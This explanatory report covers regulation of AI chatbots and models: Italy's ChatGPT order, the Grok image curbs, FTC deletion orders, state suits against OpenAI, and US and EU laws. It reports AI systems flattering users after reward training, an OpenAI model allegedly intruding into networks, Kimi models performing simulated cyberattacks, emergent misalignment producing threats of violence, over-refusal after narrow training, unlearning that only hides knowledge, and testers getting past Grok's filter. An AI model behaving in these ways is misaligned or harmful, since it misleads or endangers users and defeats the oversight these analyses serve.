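UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates, and before each release it has to assess whether the update affects anything covered by regulators' approval of the vehicle type. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

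The UN regulation also provides for identification numbers that link a car's software to its approval. A regulator needs this kind of record to calculate violation rates for each version, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to calculate them.

Newer UN rules cover automated driving systems themselves. In November 2026, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and others jointly proposed at least two rounds of amendments to them, with the last drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

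## What enforcement against general AI systems has changed so far

Enforcement against chatbots and other general AI systems has mostly changed who can use them, what features they have and what their makers disclose. Companies have also retrained models to correct bad behavior, but in the best-documented cases nobody had ordered them to.

A chatbot's maker has roughly the same choices as a robotaxi company. It can retrain the model, add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Other remedies don't change the model's answers. The company can remove a feature, restrict access by age or country, or change only its paperwork, such as a privacy notice.

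### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts that, beyond the bug, the Garante suspected OpenAI of training its models on personal data without a legal basis and without telling people. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that nothing kept out children under 13.

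On April 11, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine demands.

| The Garante's demand | OpenAI's response | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data | Published a notice | Paperwork |
| Let people object to this use of their data, even if they don't use ChatGPT | Added an online form | Feature |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or erase it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests, and said it was still researching correction | Feature, with possible effects on answers |
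| Show users the notice before they register | Added links and a pop-up window | Paperwork |
| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead | Paperwork |
| Let users keep their conversations out of training | Added an opt-out form | Feature |
| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a birth date and existing users to confirm their age | Access |
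| Plan a real age check, to start by September 30, 2023 | Hired Yoti, an age-verification company | Access |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices without that agreement | Publicity |

Garante Privacy's April 12 public notice, *ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make most of these changes. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, noted that OpenAI had last updated its privacy notice the day before.

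Italy's order worked much like the suspension of a driverless-car permit, because OpenAI couldn't serve its 1.8 million monthly users there until it satisfied the regulator. The order got results in four weeks. But only the demand about false information concerned what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI met that demand least fully.

In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected false statements where it could, for example by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Where that wasn't enough, it said, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. This is a rare case of a company naming retraining as a remedy in a regulatory proceeding. However, correcting a false statement about one person does not prevent the model from generating false statements about others.

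The first age check was also weak, since a 12-year-old could get past it by typing a false birth date. OpenAI admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed, but it could not check whether this was true. Yoti's later checks were stricter. Users could show an identity document, use a credit card, or take a selfie from which software estimated their age with an average error of 1.79 years. An error of that size makes it hard to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old.

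OpenAI adopted this age-verification system only in Italy but offered the new objection and deletion form across Europe. A chatbot company can therefore limit a remedy to the country that demanded it, especially when the remedy restricts access rather than changing the model.

### The fine that a court annulled

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its revenue in 2023. The Garante divided the fine as follows:

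- €9 million for failing to establish a legal basis for training, to inform people about it and to check users' ages
- €5.68 million for not carrying out the information campaign properly
- €320,000 for reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Irish regulator instead of the Garante

Almost 38% of the Garante's fine against OpenAI concerned a publicity campaign. The Garante did not fine OpenAI for anything ChatGPT had written, because it passed its concerns about the chatbot's inaccurate statements to the Irish regulator.

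The fine also came 18 months after most of the changes. The Garante treated some of them as a reason for leniency, and it said its emergency order had ended the main violations. The 2024 decision made one new demand, a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI on March 21, 2025, and annulled it in full on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction. Under EU law, a company with an establishment in one member state generally answers to that state's data protection authority for processing across the Union. Ireland had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Garante should have handed over the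 case. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the Irish authority could still pursue the allegations.

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been Europe's only final enforcement action of its kind under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The 2023 order still matters despite that action's failure, because OpenAI had already changed its service and the GDPR still allows national authorities to take urgent provisional measures. Another country could in principle repeat Italy's emergency order, even if it could no longer impose Italy's fine.

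### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. X first responded by limiting the image tool to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not change the tool itself. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* reported that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called this "not a solution", and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the European Commission was also dissatisfied.

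Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same the next day. The Philippines also blocked it temporarily, according to The Express Tribune (2026). On January 12, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation.

Within days, X announced a stronger remedy. Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. It would also stop generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where this is illegal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The second restriction depends on the user's location, so it is almost certainly a filter or a switched-off feature, because retraining the model would have changed its behavior everywhere.

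The remedy was incomplete, because Grok could still do what the regulators had objected to. Reuters reporters who tested it after the announcement got sexualized images from most of their requests, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The reporters were trying to make the filter fail, so their tests don't show how often ordinary users get such images, and X may well have stopped most of the images that Grok had been posting publicly.

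On January 15, Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*). The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). In the United States, Arizona's attorney general also announced an investigation into whether Grok had produced illegal images, including images of children (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*).

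X acted before any of these regulators had reached a decision. It faced potentially large fines, since Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. X also lost users immediately because of the blocks and received terrible publicity, so no one outside the company can say which pressure mattered most. The order of events suggests that governments were right to reject the first remedy, the paywall, because accepting it would have left X with much less reason to restrict the tool itself.

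### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than regulators of driverless cars by requiring companies to destroy models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy of making a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

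The clearest example is Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had developed facial recognition using its customers' pictures. A 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete, within 90 days, any models or algorithms it had developed with improperly obtained data. According to Mintz (2024), the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The evidence is the company's own statement, but lying to the FTC about compliance would have been a serious risk.

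In March 2022, the FTC imposed a similar deletion requirement on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies also paid $1.5 million for collecting children's data without proper parental consent. The deletion may have had little effect in this case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that deleting models could become a standard penalty even where their use "is not the real issue". Mintz lists a similar settlement with Edmodo, an education company.

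The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about how a system behaved. Facial recognition in its stores had wrongly identified some customers as shoplifters. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes this use-based deletion from the data-based deletion in the Everalbum case.

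Deleting a model doesn't prevent its replacement from making the same errors. Everalbum could presumably have trained a new facial recognition model on photographs it had permission to use, and that model might have been wrong in the same ways. The order dealt with where the data came from, which was the violation. Rite Aid couldn't repeat its mistakes with a new system for five years, but that was because of the ban, not the deletion.

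None of these companies ran a general AI system, and the remedy would be harder to justify against one. If 1% of a chatbot's training data were illegal, deleting the whole model would also destroy what it had learned from the other 99%. Removing only the illegal data's influence is technically difficult, and a company can't easily prove it has succeeded. Training a replacement is so expensive that deletion would still be a strong threat, but the expense would probably also make courts hesitate to order it for anything but a very serious violation.

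### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

The quickest correction of a chatbot's behavior came without a sanction. Between April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and endorsed their anger and doubts, a fault researchers call sycophancy. On April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

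OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. During training, a model learns to produce answers that receive high scores. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the new score weakened the influence of other scores that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's standard tests hadn't revealed the fault, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy and promised to add one. It also said it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when its measurements looked good.

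Like Waymo's August 2025 release, OpenAI's update had caused a regression. OpenAI could return to the old version because it runs the model on its own servers. Doing so was also safer than hurried retraining, since millions of people had already used the old version. But the rollback removed only the faults that the update had added.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of teenagers and adults. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released the original GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If the plaintiffs are right, the April rollback returned users to a version with a milder form of the same fault.

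Commercial pressure also worked in the other direction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users missed the older model's warmth so much that the company restored it for paying subscribers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Public ridicule can therefore correct a fault that annoys users, but it's less reliable when users enjoy behavior that harms some of them.

### Protections for teenagers and people in crisis

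In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It then made a series of changes:

- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls.
- In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress.
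- In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so that it could apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18.
- In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Most of these are changes to features or access. The important exception is the October update, which changed the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. In tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of its answers, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5.

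On those figures, the share of bad answers fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. It also set the standard and ran the tests. Still, a before-and-after comparison of answers is better evidence than a list of new features, and it is more than most companies have published about their remedies.

No court had ordered any of these changes. The first suit probably made OpenAI move faster, but the company was also facing bad publicity and questions from politicians. Liability is a plausible motive because a company that knowingly leaves a danger in place is in a much worse position at the next trial.

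Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a more drastic change. In November 2025, after several families had sued, it stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Like a limit on where a driverless car may operate, this removes the system from the conditions in which harm is most likely. Kentucky still sued the company a few weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the case as the first by a state against an AI chatbot, and says some other companies have begun changing their practices in case they are investigated too.

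### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Complaint*). Less than two weeks later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy and the company's treatment of minors (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). British Columbia sued in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts.

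The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious dangers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists examples such as encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

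OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports the company's claims that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or other productive purposes. But an average is a poor measure of use by the small number of teenagers who spend hours a day confiding in a chatbot, and they are most at risk.

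It's hard to tell from the allegations whether OpenAI's changes have worked. Some of the harmful conversations may predate the October 2025 update or involve models that OpenAI has since retired. The most useful evidence would be each conversation's date and model version, and the number of similar conversations that went well. OpenAI has these records, and the states may be able to obtain them before trial.

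The remedies the states could win depend partly on which claims succeed. If a court finds only that OpenAI's advertising was deceptive, the company could comply by toning down its advertising, much as Tesla satisfied California by dropping the name "Autopilot". But Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age verification, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, and Arkansas adds negligence and defective design. OpenAI would probably have to change ChatGPT itself to resolve these allegations.

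The size of any penalty in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI would depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the amount per violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each one (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). At that maximum, 10,000 violations would total $100 million, or about 0.01% of OpenAI's valuation of more than $850 billion. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading claim, the total would be $10 billion.

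The states also want court orders that would change the product. Some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). Florida went further in September, asking for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

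Keeping minors off ChatGPT would directly address harm to minors if the age checks worked. Stopping new models would address harm much less directly, because people in distress would keep using the existing models, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that a newer version can handle those conversations better. The argument for a halt rests on a different danger. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks over several days, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A court could reasonably restrict the testing of such models and still let OpenAI release a safer chatbot, but its order would have to be more precise than a ban on all new models.

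The suits may well end in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Levy reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI is already asking for rules that apply to the whole industry. A company under a costly restriction has good reason to want its rivals to face the same one.

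On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

### Laws that punish missing reports

Most of these cases rely on older privacy and consumer protection laws. Newer laws written for AI developers mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks. A company could meet all of these reporting duties and still run a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice. That might break a behavioral rule, which prohibits a company's system from doing certain things.

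California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

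One provision of SB 53 comes closer to a behavioral rule, because a large developer can also be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises to test every model for a certain danger and then skips the test has broken the law. But the company writes its own framework and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

SB 53 also covers a narrow range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harms in most suits against OpenAI, however serious, affect one person or a few people at a time, so the law does little about them.

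New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that behavioral rule with duties modeled on California's.

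Reporting duties can still help change behavior. Police notices and recall reports help regulators find faults in driverless cars, and incident reports could do the same for AI models. Penalties for failing to report also make it harder for a company to hide a fault while it decides whether a repair is worth the money. But a report is only a first step, and under these laws neither California nor New York officials can take a dangerous model out of service.

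### Laws that can change or stop a system

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the main rules, and also for withholding information or refusing to let it evaluate a model.

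Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

If people use a model only through the company's own servers, the company can carry out a recall by switching the model off for everyone in Europe within hours. If the company has published the model's parameters, anyone who has already downloaded them can keep running it after a recall.

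The table compares the main laws by the conduct they punish and the changes they allow.

| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum penalty | Power over the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing or false reports, or failing to follow a published framework | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Missing or false reports and similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
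| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Missing documents, unmanaged systemic risk, or refusing a requested measure | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| UK Online Safety Act | Failing to protect users from illegal content | 10% of revenue or £18 million | Ofcom can require specific measures |
| US state consumer protection laws | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Varies by state | Courts can order changes |

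Even the EU's rules don't make a company liable for each harmful answer. A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice hasn't necessarily created a systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that the provider had failed to manage a much larger danger, and it would probably need the model's test results and incident records to do so.

The US Congress is considering stronger powers, but none of its main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

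The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers before any harm occurs. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

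## What carries over to general AI systems

Lawmakers who want enforcement to work on chatbots as it has on driverless cars are relying on six premises:

1. Someone can check, case by case, whether the system broke the rule. Otherwise nobody can issue a fair citation.
2. People outside the company can see violations.
3. The developer controls every running copy, so that one update or one order reaches them all.
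4. The developer can narrow the operating scope enough to contain a fault while engineers work on it.
5. The developer can repair the fault without causing new ones.
6. The rule applies often enough for someone to measure the violation rate before and after the repair.

If all six premises hold, a regulator can find a fault, contain it, demand a repair and confirm that the repair worked. For driverless cars, the first four hold fairly well and the last two only in part. For a chatbot on its developer's servers, some hold better than they do for a car and others much worse.

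### Deciding what counts as a violation

A police officer and an engineer will nearly always agree on whether a car illegally passed a school bus, because the bus's stop arm is either out or folded. Rules for chatbots are often vaguer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models OpenAI's published rules for its own models and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the three agreed about 70% of the time. Their kappa score was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

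Where five OpenAI models differed most in their answers, the judges faulted all five in 9.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.7% where the answers were most alike. The study traced some of these failures to rules that contradicted each other. A regulator can't fairly punish a company for breaking one rule when the only alternative was to break another.

However, Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so ordinary cases should be easier. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applying a written safety policy agreed unanimously on an average of 87.7% of responses. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people shown the relevant rule matched the researchers' label 81.6% of the time, but only 72.6% on responses written to be borderline.

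Regulators can reduce the disagreement by writing narrower rules. Compliance with traffic law is easy to check largely because legislators broke "drive safely" into many specific duties. Similarly, "do not tell a user under 18 how much of these drugs to take to get high" leaves far fewer doubtful cases than "do not harm minors". But a narrow rule misses any harm that regulators didn't think of.

Agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email or editing files, can be easier to judge because they leave a record of what they did. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people agreed on 27 of 30 agent runs in one set of tests. A committee of three AI models agreed with the human verdict on 24 of the 30, but caught only one of the five violations the people had found. When violations are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have a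 high agreement rate.

### Private conversations

Violations by chatbots are harder to detect than those by driverless cars, which happen on public streets in front of witnesses. Chatbot conversations are private, and the only witness may be a teenager who wanted the forbidden answer and won't report it. Outsiders usually learn of such conversations much later, through a lawsuit or a grieving family.

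Regulators can partly make up for this by opening test accounts and asking the questions themselves, as Reuters reporters did with Grok. This is far easier than testing a car, because a small team could send a chatbot 3,000 requests in a day, while staging 3,000 encounters between a car and a school bus on a test track would take months. But systematic testing is still incomplete. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to users who ask for help with a terrorist attack.

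Testers using test accounts may not write like real users, and they may miss faults that appear only after weeks of conversation. A company might also recognize the accounts and treat them differently. The regulator therefore also needs some evidence from real conversations.

A company could search its own logs with regulator-approved software and report only the number of relevant requests and forbidden answers. An independent auditor could then read a small random sample with names removed. This would protect most users' privacy, though not perfectly, because people reveal who they are in what they write. Agents are somewhat more visible when they act on other companies' websites and servers, which keep their own records.

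### Copies that nobody can recall

Driverless cars meet this premise well, because the company can update its whole fleet. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has even more control, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

Open-weight models are the clear exception. Their developers publish the weights (the learned parameters), so a recall can't reach the copies that other people run and alter. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had built an agent partly on a Kimi model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and that DoorDash used another Kimi model for lower-level work.

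The best time to act on an open-weight model is therefore before its weights are public. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network after testers had given it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A regulator with the right powers could have demanded changes before the planned release of the weights.

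Moonshot made a change of its own to the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after noticing that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in two stages of training, removed the material from both, and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared versions of the model on a test that gives it a program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program.

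| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove much of one without damaging the other. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% in Moonshot's own testing, so the benefit to the public may be even smaller. Few companies publish comparisons of a model with and without a safety measure, and regulators should ask for more of these comparisons.

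Businesses that build products on someone else's model create a milder form of the problem. They often keep using one fixed version, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, because an update can change their product without warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives examples of such changes in Anthropic's Claude models, including a version that wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. A business that has experienced this has good reason to put off an update, even one with a safety fix.

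If the developer hosts the model, it can retire the faulty version or put a filter in front of every version at once. Deciding who should receive the notice is harder, because the fault may come from the instructions that the business using the model gave it. The notice should probably go to both the developer and the business, with whichever one can fix the fault required to do so.

### Limits by age, tool or topic

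A freeway ban works because a driverless car's map shows whether the car is on a freeway. Similar bans exist for general AI systems, but most have less certain boundaries.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No open-ended chats for users under 18 | The company mistakes a child for an adult |
| Tool | An agent can't make payments or send email | The agent gets the same result with another tool |
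| Topic | No answers about drug doses | A user disguises the question, or the filter blocks a harmless one |

Limiting an agent's tools comes closest to a freeway ban. If an agent has no access to a payment system, it can't spend money, however badly its model behaves. Engineers can enforce this in ordinary code outside the model. The limit is weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because those programs can replace many other tools.

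How well an age limit works depends on how well the system checks age. Topic limits depend on software that recognizes the topic, so they are more like a ban on driving in "dangerous places" than a ban on freeways. A company could instruct the model to avoid the topic, but *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests that such instructions mostly make a model more or less cautious overall, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

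Topic limits, like the freeway ban, also reduce safety in some cases. A filter that blocks every question about doses will sometimes block a teenager who is asking whether a friend has taken too much. The filter should therefore give emergency advice whenever it blocks such a question.

### Side effects of narrow retraining

The premise about repairs doesn't fully hold for driverless cars, since one of Waymo's updates created the school-bus fault. Language models may be harder to repair without causing new faults, because the same parameters influence answers on every subject.

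López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on examples of refusals raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate on a standard set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. A regulator that tested only the manipulative requests would have missed this second effect and judged the training a success.

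*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that models refuse some harmless requests because harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to treat as a reason to refuse. A question about killing a computer process, for example, shares a word with a question about killing a person.

Better training data can reduce wrongful refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of requests on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On new pairs, the model refused 4% of the requests it should have answered, down from 33%, and still refused 88% of those it should have refused, down from 92%. Whether that four-point drop in correct refusals is acceptable depends on the harm involved, and a regulator should make that choice openly.

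The effects of narrow training can also spread in a more alarming way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to express hostility to humans in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. One prompt asked a model to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code said it would "end the friendship", while the model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

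GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both of two training runs. Both were big models from the largest families, with more than 200 billion parameters each, so the result matters more for leading systems than "two in twelve" suggests. In the affected runs, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept 93% of the new coding skill on average. However, one model whose training was stopped early still behaved like the fully trained version when testers provoked it.

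These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. They don't show that safety repairs make models hostile, since no company would repair a chatbot by training it on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing one pattern of internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But researchers still dispute why the effects of narrow training spread, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so engineers can't yet predict every side effect of a repair.

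Repeating old tests can reveal side effects, but the average score is not enough. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared old and new versions of several models and found that an update could raise average accuracy and still break individual cases that used to work. No single warning sign predicted which ones. For agents, *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes rerunning an unchanged set of tests before accepting an update, and checking the agent's steps as well as its results. Testing results alone would miss an agent that reaches the right answer after silently dropping a safety check.

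### How long unlearning lasts

A developer may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Retraining from scratch without the material is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that alter a finished model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the effect lasts on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

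Researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts about cyberattacks, then retrained it on 80% of those facts and tested it on the other 20%. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, retraining on some facts should not have brought back the others.

| Method | Cyberattack questions right after unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
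| RMU, a common method | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with two added techniques | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining restored about 90% of what the model had lost through RMU, so the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points. The best combination did much better on both measures. Xiao and colleagues say this is because most methods alter the few strongest patterns in the model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores, while theirs alters many weaker ones.

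One good result on a small model isn't conclusive. *BLADE* (2026) reports that two other recent unlearning methods lost some of their effect when researchers retrained the models. Knowledge that is hidden but not removed may be acceptable in a chatbot on the developer's own servers, since ordinary users can't retrain the model. For an open-weight model, a regulator should assume that someone will try. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it can similarly hide the fault from the detector instead of removing it.

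### Frequent faults and rare disasters

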